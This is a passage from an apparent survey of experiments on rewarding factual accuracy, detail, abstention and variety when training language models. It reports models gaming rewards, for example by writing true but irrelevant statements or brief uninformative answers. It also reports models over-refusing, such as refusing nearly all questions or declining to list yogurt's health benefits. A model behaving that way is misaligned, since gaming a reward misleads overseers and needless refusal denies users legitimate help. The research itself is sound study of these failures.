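| RL, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

Binary RAR reduced long-form hallucination by 39.3% in relative terms. It lowered the AlpacaEval score by 1.4%, while VeriScore lowered it by 22.8%. Rewarding overall quality made long answers less accurate, which suggests that a language model's overall ratings have some of the same weaknesses as a human rater's.

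This is good evidence for Binary RAR but weaker evidence against continuous rewards in general. The description of the VeriScore baseline includes no relevance bonus, which made a large difference in Meta's experiments. Binary RAR's advantage also varied with the model. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, training with VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval score only from 41.7% to 38.4%.

*Only Say What You Know* reports a separate comparison of the two rewards in four models, using VeriScore's F1 score. In each model, the two rewards produced scores within 0.7 points of each other. Both raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B by about 6.5 points but barely improved those of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. F1 measures detail as well as precision, so a model that becomes more precise by making fewer claims may gain little. The comparison doesn't include AlpacaEval, where the two rewards had differed most.

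### How a yes-or-no reward can preserve detail

Under Binary RAR, "I don't know" scores 1, the same as a full and accurate answer. The KL penalty explains why the model didn't abstain every time. At the theoretical optimum under this penalty, answers with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as in the starting model.

Suppose the starting model gives a detailed, accurate answer 20% of the time, answers "I don't know" 5% of the time, and contradicts the evidence 75% of the time (these numbers are invented). With β set very low, the ideal trained model almost never contradicts the evidence. It keeps the 4 to 1 ratio between the other two responses, so it gives the detailed answer 80% of the time and answers "I don't know" 20% of the time. A continuous reward would magnify any small difference in score between two accurate answers, even one that came only from style.

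Long answers are still at a disadvantage, because each extra claim is another chance to fail. In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly removed incorrect claims.

On PopQA, a set of short questions about famous and obscure subjects, the trained model abstained on 55.2% of them. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When Chen, Asai and colleagues told it to guess, it got 20.6% of all the questions right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not forgotten the facts.

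Training doesn't always stay close to the theoretical optimum. In one test with β at 0.001, the model learned to give brief, uninformative answers, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The final settings were 0.001 for Qwen3-8B and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B, so developers may have to tune β for each model.

The reward also accepts some invented claims, because the checker is instructed to pass information that doesn't appear in the retrieved passages as long as nothing contradicts it. For example, an invented hobby in the biography of an obscure person would probably pass. The final evaluation required evidence for each claim, so the measured improvement doesn't depend on this leniency.

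### Rewarding the points that an answer should cover

Binary RAR and counts of correct claims don't measure whether an answer contains the particular facts that the question requires. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each question a checklist, or rubric, of required and optional points. Two language models drafted each checklist and a third merged the drafts.

The coverage score is 0.8 times the share of required points the answer includes. If the answer includes all of them, it also earns 0.2 times the share of optional points it includes. An answer with six of eight required points scores 0.6, and one with all eight and half of the optional points scores 0.9. The grounding score is 1 if the judge finds every factual sentence supported, and 0 if any sentence is unsupported or contradicted.

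The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B that differed only in the reward. They tested these models on creative-writing prompts from Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compared each model's writing with that of a fixed baseline model.

| Reward | Grounding | Coverage | Factual sentences per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.208 |
| Grounding | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.108 |
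| Grounding, detail and relevance | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.206 |
| Grounding and coverage | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.180 |
| Grounding, coverage and relevance | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.292 |
| Coverage | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.376 |

Rewarding grounding alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but it reduced coverage and halved the win rate for creative writing. Rewarding coverage alone did the reverse. A soft mixture, 0.5 · grounding + 0.4 · coverage + 0.1 · relevance, improved all three measures.

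The mixture helps on hard questions, where every answer in a GRPO group may contain an unsupported sentence. A reward for grounding alone then gives them all 0, and the model learns nothing from them. The mixture still gives more complete answers a higher reward. But it raises grounding much less than the grounding reward alone, to 0.273 instead of 0.412.

Most of the apparent loss of coverage came from one of the four tests, which asked for biographies without supplying a document. Coverage there fell from 0.39 to 0.04 with the grounding reward and to 0.05 with the coverage reward, so the drop wasn't specific to the grounding reward. Averaged over the other three tests, grounding alone lowered coverage from 0.48 to 0.43, while the mixture raised it to 0.65. The trade-off is therefore smaller than the table suggests, and the mixture did better.

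The loss of detail was clearest for questions about a supplied document. Rewarding grounding alone raised the share of fully supported answers from 0.44 to 0.81, but it cut coverage from 0.60 to 0.43 and halved the number of factual sentences.

Wang, Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a version of Llama 8B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Training with the grounding reward alone cut its creative-writing win rate from 0.046 to 0.016, while the mixture raised it very slightly, to 0.058. In early runs with the grounding reward, the model's answers became much shorter within a few training steps, so the researchers had to add a penalty for very short answers.

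The creative-writing results suggest that a strict reward for accuracy can harm writing that doesn't need to be accurate. But these results depend on a single language-model judge. On the other tests, the model trained on coverage wrote more than twice as many factual sentences as the starting model. If its stories were longer too, the judge may have scored them higher partly because of their length.

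*Eat Your Precision* (2026) offers another way to stop a coverage reward from encouraging padding. It counts a statement towards precision only if it is correct and necessary, so most facts about immigration law in the Leon Wildes answer would lower its precision. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and coverage, much like VeriScore's F1, so it stays low when either is low.

### Why two all-or-nothing rewards had different effects

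Binary RAR and the grounding reward both give zero reward to an answer that contains even one fault. The researchers tried both on Qwen3-4B. The model's AlpacaEval score rose slightly with Binary RAR, from 41.7% to 43.0%. With the grounding reward, its coverage fell and its creative writing got much worse.

The most likely reason is that Binary RAR penalises only claims that the evidence contradicts, whereas the grounding reward also penalises claims that the evidence doesn't mention. If 1% of sentences contradict the evidence and another 4% have no support, an answer with 20 sentences passes Binary RAR 82% of the time and the grounding test 36% of the time. Cutting it to five sentences raises those rates to 95% and 77%. The grounding reward therefore gives the model a much stronger incentive to write less.

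Leniency alone can't explain the result. When Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, the model learned to write true but less relevant statements. Judging the answer as a whole seems to have mattered too, perhaps because an extra true sentence then doesn't increase the reward.

The training also differed. Chen, Asai and colleagues chose a KL penalty strong enough to keep the answers informative, while Wang, Yang and colleagues list no KL setting. The Binary RAR team also stopped training if the model's score on any test of general ability, including AlpacaEval, fell by more than 10%. This is sensible for a developer, but it means they chose the final model partly by the same scores they used to show it had kept its abilities.

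Finally, the two teams used different tests to look for damage. AlpacaEval contains everyday requests and doesn't check answers against a list of required points, so the Binary RAR model could have lost some coverage or become worse at fiction without a large change in its score. Nobody has yet varied the definition of a fault, the KL penalty and the stopping rule one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed.

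### Rewarding facts the model already knows

A checklist written by stronger models may include facts that the model in training has never learned. By Schulman's reasoning, rewarding the model for including such facts could teach it to make things up. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by drawing the checklist from the model's own knowledge.

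The base model answers each question eight times, and the claims that Wikipedia supports go on a list of facts for that question. Training rewards an answer for the share of listed facts it states correctly, and for the share it gets right among those it mentions. If the list has 12 facts and the answer states nine correctly, gets one wrong and omits two, these scores are 0.75 and 0.9. A small model, trained on the base model's true and false claims, also estimates how likely each claim in the answer is to be true.

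In tests on Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, rewards based on FActScore consistently improved precision but reduced coverage. The knowledge-consistency reward gave the best balance of the two. It also needs no web searches during training, which makes it much cheaper to run.

However, the method does little to encourage the model to admit ignorance. "I don't know" contains no claims, so it scores zero on every part of the reward that measures facts, and a wild guess can't score lower. The method may therefore work better for questions on which the model has some knowledge than for those on which it has none.

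### The hallucination tax

Many developers now use reinforcement learning chiefly to improve reasoning, rewarding a model when its final answer to a mathematics or coding problem is correct. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compared two reasoning models with similar models without this training. The reasoning models had lower factual precision, at 44.7% for DeepSeek-R1 compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and 38.3% for QwQ-32B compared with 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. Yet GPT-4o rated QwQ's answers better than Qwen's 68% of the time.

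*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) gave this side effect its name. The paper studies it with mathematics problems that have no answer because, for example, a necessary condition is missing or two conditions conflict. The tax occurs when training makes a model more likely to answer such a problem instead of pointing out that it can't be solved. Training on the same problems can also teach the model to notice what is missing.

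Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models on three benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. They examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to false steps in the reasoning. A reward for the final answer does not correct a false step if the answer happens to be right. It also provides no training signal when every attempt fails, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time may never learn to correct it. Li and Ng propose checking each sentence of the reasoning against evidence, then rewarding supported sentences and penalising contradicted ones.

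In four of the six groups of models they compared, the reasoning model had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers, not by reinforcement learning, so the comparison offers only limited direct evidence about reinforcement learning. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) concludes that the effect of reasoning training on hallucination depends on whether a model had both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Models with only one of these made more factual errors than models without reasoning training, while combining the two could reduce hallucination. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes the effect as still an open question for models with the full sequence of training.

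Longer reasoning doesn't in itself seem to cause more hallucination. In one part of *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that checks answers against a fully specified artificial world, GPT-5.5 hallucinated 4.8% of the time both with reasoning off and with it set to high. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose slightly, from 7.2% to 8.0%. *PhantomBench* (2026) found more hallucination in reasoning models, but one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, hallucinated less at a medium reasoning setting than at a low one. These tests vary how long a model reasons after it has been trained, so they don't rule out an effect from the training itself.

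### Rewarding "I don't know"

The theory of guessing suggests that scoring abstentions above wrong answers would reduce guessing. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *TruthRL*, using GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared it with a binary reward that gives −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers.

With the three-level reward, an abstention scores above the average of its GRPO group exactly when the group contains more wrong answers than correct ones. In a group with one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, the average is −0.25, so training makes abstention more likely. With two correct answers, one abstention and one wrong answer, the average is +0.25, so training makes abstention less likely. The model therefore learns to answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Under the binary reward,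 abstaining never scores better than a mistake.

The following results for Llama-3.1-8B are averages over four sets of short factual questions, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Training | Wrong, no documents | Correct, no documents | Wrong, with documents | Correct, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 32.1% | 54.1% | 37.7% |
| RLHF | 57.8% | 20.7% | 49.6% | 42.9% |
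| Binary reward | 63.3% | 36.7% | 47.7% | 52.2% |
| TruthRL | 20.5% | 31.0% | 18.8% | 44.4% |

When the model had no documents, TruthRL removed more than half of the wrong answers and kept nearly all of the correct ones. The binary reward produced the most correct answers, but the model trained with it almost never declined to answer. RLHF reduced errors when the model had documents and increased them when it had to rely on memory. InstructGPT showed roughly the opposite pattern, another sign that the effect of RLHF on hallucination depends heavily on the data and the test.

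If the reward for abstaining is too large, a model can learn to refuse almost every question. KnowRL, another of the methods that Amatya and colleagues retrained, gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for abstaining and −1 for a mistake. When a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns 3p − 1 on average, so abstaining earns more whenever p is below two-thirds, which could be almost always on hard questions. In four of their runs, the model refused between 97% and 100% of questions. With the published learning rate and an initial round of SFT, it refused only 0.2%.

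They also tested the version of KnowRL that its developers released. Its reported accuracy on 500 SimpleQA questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but this measure leaves out refusals. The model's refusal rate rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

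## Experiments that balance several rewards in one model

Most models in the previous section learned one fixed balance between accuracy, detail and relevance, which can't suit every user. Other experiments keep the rewards separate and test whether one model, or a few models in combination, can provide different balances on request.

### Setting the weights before training

The simplest method is to train a reward model for each property, choose the weights, and use reinforcement learning to maximise the weighted sum. The convexity argument implies that suitable weights exist for any trade-off on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no property can improve without another getting worse. But each set of weights needs another training run. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) needed eleven runs and 102 GPU hours to vary the weights on two rewards in steps of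 10%.

The chosen weights can also be a poor guide to each reward's influence if the rewards have different scales. Suppose a model writes four answers to one prompt, and the developer adds an accuracy score of 0 or 1 to an interest score out of 10. The table shows the totals before and after GRPO's usual adjustment for the group's average and spread. The last column shows the result of applying that adjustment to each reward before adding them.

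| Answer | Accuracy | Interest | Total | Adjusted total | Adjusted separately, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and dull | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1.21 | −0.34 |
| Accurate and fairly interesting | 1 | 6 | 7 | +0.73 | +1.45 |
| False and rather dull | 0 | 4 | 4 | −0.73 | −1.45 |
| False and very interesting | 0 | 8 | 8 | +1.21 | +0.34 |

When the rewards are simply added together, training favours the false but very interesting answer, because interest scores vary much more than accuracy scores. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into computer programs, describes the same danger. When each reward is adjusted separately, the accurate and fairly interesting answer ranks first.

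Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) proposed this change to GRPO in *GDPO*. They point out that the usual method loses information even when the rewards have the same scale. Suppose two answers are graded on two pass-or-fail rewards, and one answer fails both. GRPO gives the other answer the same adjusted score whether it passes one or both, whereas GDPO gives it twice as high a score for passing both as for passing one.

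Separate adjustment can also exaggerate trivial differences. If the four interest scores were 5, 5, 5 and 5.1, the last would become +1.73, more than an answer gains for being accurate in the table above.

Under GDPO, an easy reward still crowded out a hard one. Liu and colleagues trained a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. Before training, it got 55.4% of problems right on AIME, a difficult competition, but exceeded the limit 85.6% of the time. GDPO cut the rate of exceeding the limit to 0.2%, but accuracy fell to 53.1%. GRPO did worse on both, at 2.1% and 50.2%. Halving the weight on the length reward hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit.

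Rewarding a short answer only if it was also correct helped. With this rule, GDPO reached 57.7% accuracy, and 12.3% of answers were too long. A developer could likewise reward interestingness only in accurate answers, much as LaMDA's raters could call a reply interesting only if it made sense. Agnihotri's thresholds have a similar purpose. But Liu and colleagues tested only tool use, mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result.

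### Averaging the parameters of specialised models

A method called Rewarded Soups avoids a new training run for each set of weights. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the developer makes several copies of one starting model, trains each on a different reward, and then averages their parameters:

θ = w₁ · θ₁ + w₂ · θ₂

If a parameter is 0.30 in the accurate model and 0.50 in the witty one, averaging them with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 gives 0.35. The developer does this for every parameter and gets a new model without further training.

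Averaging the two models' parameters could make each answer somewhat accurate and somewhat witty, unlike picking one of the models at random for each answer. But the merged model may not do as well on average as random picking. Averaging assumes that behaviour changes smoothly as the parameters move from one model to the other, and it requires models with the same architecture and starting point.

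In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) merged models trained on conflicting preferences. They trained six copies of Tulu-7B, an open chatbot model, one each to write for a schoolchild, write for a PhD student, be concise, be thorough, be friendly and funny, and be unfriendly. GPT-4 chose the preferred answers for each copy. The researchers then merged three copies at a time, one from each opposing pair, and tested the eight resulting combinations on 50 prompts. For comparison, they trained a single model on all eight combinations, with the desired one stated in the prompt.

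| Method | Average win rate, GPT-4 as judge | Average win rate, people as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Preferences in the prompt, no extra training | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| One model trained on all combinations | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Merged parameters | 55.2% | 55.3% |

GPT-4 and human judges both preferred the two trained, personalised methods to ordinary RLHF on average, but they disagreed about which of the two was better. In direct comparisons, the models merged by parameter averaging beat the single model 53.0% of the time according to GPT-4 and 43.8% according to people. Parameter averaging is therefore a reasonable way to reduce the amount of training, though people preferred the single model.

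The results provide little evidence about humour or accuracy. Jang and colleagues combined the verdicts on all three preferences into one win or loss, so an answer could win without being funny. Accuracy was not one of the preferences, so an answer would not have lost points for a joke that introduced a false claim.

### Stating the weights in the prompt

Researchers can also train a single model to follow reward weights given in its prompt. In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used their version, directional preference alignment, to train Mistral-7B to balance helpfulness against verbosity.

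The researchers first trained a reward model to give each answer a separate score for each property. They then paired every training prompt with five random sets of weights and had the language model write 16 answers for each set. The reward model scored the answers, and the researchers kept the one with the highest weighted sum for each set. They fine-tuned the language model to imitate these answers, with the weights written at the start of the prompt. They repeated the process four times.

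Suppose the weights are 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity. An answer with a helpfulness of 70 and a verbosity of 60 scores 56 − 36 = 20. A shorter answer with a helpfulness of 60 and a verbosity of 35 scores 48 − 21 = 27, so the model learns to write the shorter one when given these weights. With weights of 1 and 0, it learns to write the longer one.

The method scored higher on its own reward model than a DPO model trained from the same SFT model on the same preference dataset. With GPT-4 as the judge on AlpacaEval, the two performed about equally well. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the reward model and GPT-4 give high scores to different kinds of responses, and warn that the method may amplify any bias in the reward model. Users also cannot control truthfulness separately, because it is one of four ratings averaged into the helpfulness score.

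Rewards-in-Context puts target scores in the prompt instead of weights. Lee and colleagues explain that it uses supervised fine-tuning on answers labelled with the scores they received. The user then asks for the scores they want, but that combination may be impossible to achieve. Wang, Lin and colleagues raise this objection to SteerLM, a similar method, with the example of a very helpful summary of *Romeo and Juliet* that uses hardly any words. The training data contains no such answer to imitate, so the result is unpredictable. Using weights avoids the problem because the user asks only for the best available compromise.

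### Letting the prompt determine the weights

Users may not want to choose weights. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model that sets them automatically. It gives each answer 19 scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network called a gate uses the prompt to assign each score a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

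In a made-up example, the gate might give correctness a weight of 0.7 and coherence 0.3 for a history question, but 0.2 and 0.8 for a bedtime story. An answer that scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for coherence would then get a combined score of 0.75 for the history question and 0.50 for the story. An answer that scores 0.5 and 0.9 would get 0.62 and 0.82, so which answer ranks higher depends on the request.

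Most of the 19 scores rise with length, so ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each of them. The multiple is set so that the adjusted score is uncorrelated with verbosity in a reference dataset. This should discourage padding, but it may also undervalue answers that are long because they are complete.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. Wang, Xiong and colleagues built it on an ordinary reward model that scored 83.6. The improvement came mainly from difficult chat questions and reasoning, while the score for ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. The parts they added had their own training data, so the use of separate scores for named qualities may not explain the whole gain.

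An ordinary reward model's scores also depend on the prompt, so ArmoRM's advantage is that a developer can inspect the weight on each reward and see if, for example, correctness counts for very little in medical questions. But the gate learns these weights from overall preferences, so if raters overlook medical errors, it may give correctness too little weight in those questions.

### Two new methods from 2026

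Lee and colleagues published MAESTRO in October 2026. It trains one model with the reward weights written in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". At each step, it tries a sample of weights, measures the rewards, and makes the weights that the model handled worst more likely to appear in the next round of training.

The best reward weights for training vary from task to task. When Lee and colleagues used mostly balanced weights throughout, the model learned a good range of trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness. The range collapsed when they used the same approach for humour and helpfulness, where training with mostly extreme weights worked better.

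Their main measure is hypervolume, which for two rewards is the area that a method's outcomes cover on a graph. Outcomes of (3, 1) and (1, 3) cover an area of 5, measured from zero. Adding a compromise at (2.5, 2.5) raises it to 7.25. A large hypervolume can come from high scores, a wide range of trade-offs or both.

The next table compares methods based on Llama-2-7B. Bone Soups is a version of Rewarded Soups that trains each copy on an unevenly weighted mixture of rewards instead of a single reward. Panacea feeds the reward weights into small added layers.

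| Method | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Good and faithful summaries | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 | 9.0 |

The GPU hours are for harmlessness and helpfulness. MAESTRO clearly did best on the first two pairs, but its lead over Bone Soups on summaries is far smaller than the variation between training runs. It came third on summaries when measured instead by average reward under the requested weights, with 0.60, behind Panacea at 0.67 and Bone Soups at 0.65.

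Lee and colleagues also found that MAESTRO matched or beat the eleven models with fixed reward weights. A shared model shouldn't be able to beat a separate model that has reached the optimum for its weights, so those eleven had probably not finished improving. A model trained only on harmlessness and helpfulness could also trade humour against helpfulness when prompted to. Its range was four to five times as wide as the base model's with the same prompts, so it had evidently learned something general about following stated weights.

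Xie, Ban and colleagues (July 2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, found that an earlier method, MO-ODPO, often gave answers with similar rewards whatever weights it received. To address this, their method, MI-EPO, has the model write two answers and applies DPO separately for each property, multiplying each loss by the requested weight. It then makes the same answers less likely under a different, randomly chosen set of weights. This increases the mutual information between weights and answers, which is how much an answer reveals about the weights used to produce it.

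MI-EPO had a hypervolume of 5.84 on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour together, compared with 3.12 for MO-ODPO, 2.00 for Rewards-in-Context and 1.82 for Rewarded Soups. With three rewards, its 87% lead over MO-ODPO is equivalent to a shape only about 23% bigger in every direction. The average reward under the requested weights rose from 0.27 to 0.35. Xie and colleagues also found that when the weights stayed the same, rewards varied slightly less for MI-EPO than for MO-ODPO, and least for Rewarded Soups.

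Training a model to vary its answers with the reward weights makes sense only when the best answer depends on those weights. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" may be the best reply under a wide range of weights, but this part of the training would still favour variation.

Neither study tested the other's method, but both tested MO-ODPO, with different results. It was the strongest baseline for Xie and colleagues, but Lee and colleagues couldn't get it to produce a useful range of trade-offs with Llama-2-7B. They attribute this to their setup, not to the method. Rankings of these methods evidently depend a good deal on the model and training details.

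### When the rewards conflict

Lee and colleagues checked how much each pair of rewards conflicted by scoring answers from a model trained on neither. They counted how often the two reward models ranked two answers in the same order, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Rewards | Same order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.66 |
| Humour and helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.43 |
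| Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.19 |

The harmlessness and helpfulness rewards usually conflicted, so improving one tended to lower the other. The rewards for summary quality and faithfulness were almost independent. If two scores are fully independent, about one answer in 100 is in the top tenth for both, and training can make such answers common, so there is little need to choose between the properties. When Lee and colleagues replaced the summary-quality reward with another that was also nearly independent of faithfulness, MAESTRO gave almost the same summaries whatever the weights. Even separate models for each set of weights differed only slightly.

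The correlations in MAESTRO are encouraging for making summaries both good and accurate, but they depend on how the reward models define "good". In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, training for factual consistency made summaries less detailed, and GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the original summaries. Scores from a judge that favors detail may therefore conflict with accuracy in a way that the rewards in MAESTRO didn't measure. The correlations also come from ordinary answers, and a conflict could appear once training has made both scores high.

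Reward models can also create conflicts that users wouldn't recognise. On one dataset, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused to list the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward used in training favoured such refusals, while another harmlessness reward penalised them. The humour reward came from a classifier, which Lee and colleagues say favours brief, casual replies over long explanations. Some of the conflict between humour and helpfulness is therefore about length, and a detailed explanation that was also funny might have received a low humour score.

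### How little of this evidence concerns facts

Most of these studies used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, and focused on helpfulness and harmlessness. The MAESTRO and MI-EPO experiments also limited answers to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so they don't test accuracy over several paragraphs. The studies usually evaluate the final model with a learned reward, often the same one used to train it. Lee and colleagues, however, rescored the answers for harmlessness and helpfulness with new reward models. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context did much worse than before, which suggests it had learned the quirks of the original reward models.

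MAESTRO's faithfulness reward comes closest to a test of hallucination, since it penalises content that the original post doesn't support. But the reported results come from the same automatic detector that supplied the reward. Wu and colleagues' experiment, which varied the weight on relevance, is stronger evidence about accuracy because human raters also checked their standard model for factual errors.

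*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) used about a dozen principles, including factuality, empathy, detail and sycophancy. In this method, called MORLAIF, GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of answers on one principle at a time, and each set of comparisons trained a separate preference model. Williams then combined the preference models' scores into one reward and trained several language models with PPO.

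People who chatted with two versions of Llama-2-7B preferred, by a large margin, the one trained on separate principles to the one trained on a single overall score. Williams notes that a weighted sum is mathematically equivalent to a single reward, so the advantage must be practical. Narrow questions seem easier to learn. The preference models were generally more accurate on individual principles than on overall preference, though the benefit of separating the principles shrank as models got larger.

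Williams also tried other ways to combine the scores, such as using only the lowest one or the median. Williams compared the resulting chatbots only for GPT-2-medium, and the differences were no larger than would be expected by chance. This is a little surprising, since using the lowest score should penalize a serious factual error much more than averaging does.

Williams measured win rates and did not count false claims, so these results don't show that MORLAIF made the models more accurate. GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged factuality without looking anything up, so it could have rewarded answers that merely sounded accurate.

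The separate scores revealed a fault in the human data. When Williams fitted weights to people's choices in HH-RLHF, sycophancy was the only principle with a negative weight, which indicates that people tended to choose the more sycophantic answer. A developer could set that weight to zero, or make it positive to discourage sycophancy, without collecting new labels. Williams found that this made the combined score slightly worse at predicting people's choices.

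## Experiments on interestingness and creative writing

An anecdote that delights one reader may bore another who has heard it before, so raters can't check interestingness against a source the way they can check a date. LaMDA's raters judged interestingness one reply at a time, so they couldn't tell whether the model was giving everyone the same witty reply.

A reward model has the same limitation. Suppose people ask a chatbot for a metaphor about time, and it can answer that time is a river or that time is a thief. If raters slightly prefer the river, the average reward is highest when everybody gets the river. The hundredth river metaphor gets the same score as the first, because the reward model scores each answer without reference to the others. Only the KL penalty favours variety, by keeping the chatbot close to its original range of answers.

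### How training narrows the range of answers

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) measured this loss of variety in a model that summarised Reddit posts. The model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts after SFT, and another 16 after RLHF. GPT-4 rated the RLHF summaries more highly, but they were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure of variety, based on contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference.

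Raising β made the summaries of each post even more alike, although it should have kept the model closer to its more varied starting point. Real training can therefore differ from the theoretical optimum in the direction of an effect as well as its size. The experiment is also weak evidence about creative writing, since summaries of one post ought to be similar. In early tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful loss of variety, possibly because their measures suit short texts.

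*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a more creative task, continuing poems, with versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 saved at different stages of training. Its diversity score is 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between answers to the same prompt. The score roughly halved at each stage, from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. Some of the base model's variety may have been of little use, because base models often wander off the subject.

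Researchers disagree about how much of the loss SFT causes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT can leave a model with too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the data, which probably explains the disagreement. Training examples can also introduce particular clichés. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, researchers traced one open model's habit of writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

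### Raters' preference for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues argue that the preference labels themselves push models towards conventional writing. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, they will favour the more typical of two equally good answers. The paper represents this as

r(answer) = true quality + α · log π_ref(answer)

where π_ref is the base model, whose probabilities serve as a measure of how typical a text is. A positive α means that raters give extra credit for typicality.

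To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. Raters had given both answers in each pair the same correctness score. Answers to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to have higher helpfulness scores. The estimated α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an α of 0.57 means that if one answer's words are twice as probable on average, raters prefer it about 60% of the time.

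Some of this preference may be reasonable. The pairs match on correctness but not on clarity or completeness, and a clear, fluent answer is likely to be more probable and more helpful. The correctness scores also come from raters, who miss errors.

Putting the biased reward into the solution to the RLHF goal gives a new probability for each answer proportional to

π_ref(answer)^(1 + α/β) · e^(true quality/β)

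Suppose the starting model tells one joke 60% of the time and an equally good one 40% of the time. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent on π_ref is 2 and the trained model tells the first joke 69% of the time. Lowering β to 0.025 raises the exponent to 5, and the trained model then tells the first joke 88% of the time.

The estimate of 0.57 can't go directly into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, 0.57 becomes 0.0057, and with β at 0.1 the exponent is about 1.06 instead of 6.7. Long answers can differ greatly in total log-probability, so the bias could still matter, but the estimate doesn't show that it causes most of the collapse. The bias also can't explain the variety that Tülu 3 lost during SFT, before any training on preference pairs.

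Training seems to hide much of the variety in a model's answers without destroying it. *Verbalized Sampling* tries to recover that variety by asking the model for five answers along with the probability of each. People rated the variety of the answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
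| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list produced most of the gain. A model writing a list has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them, which it can't do across separate requests.

### Similar answers from different models

Using another chatbot may not add much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success.

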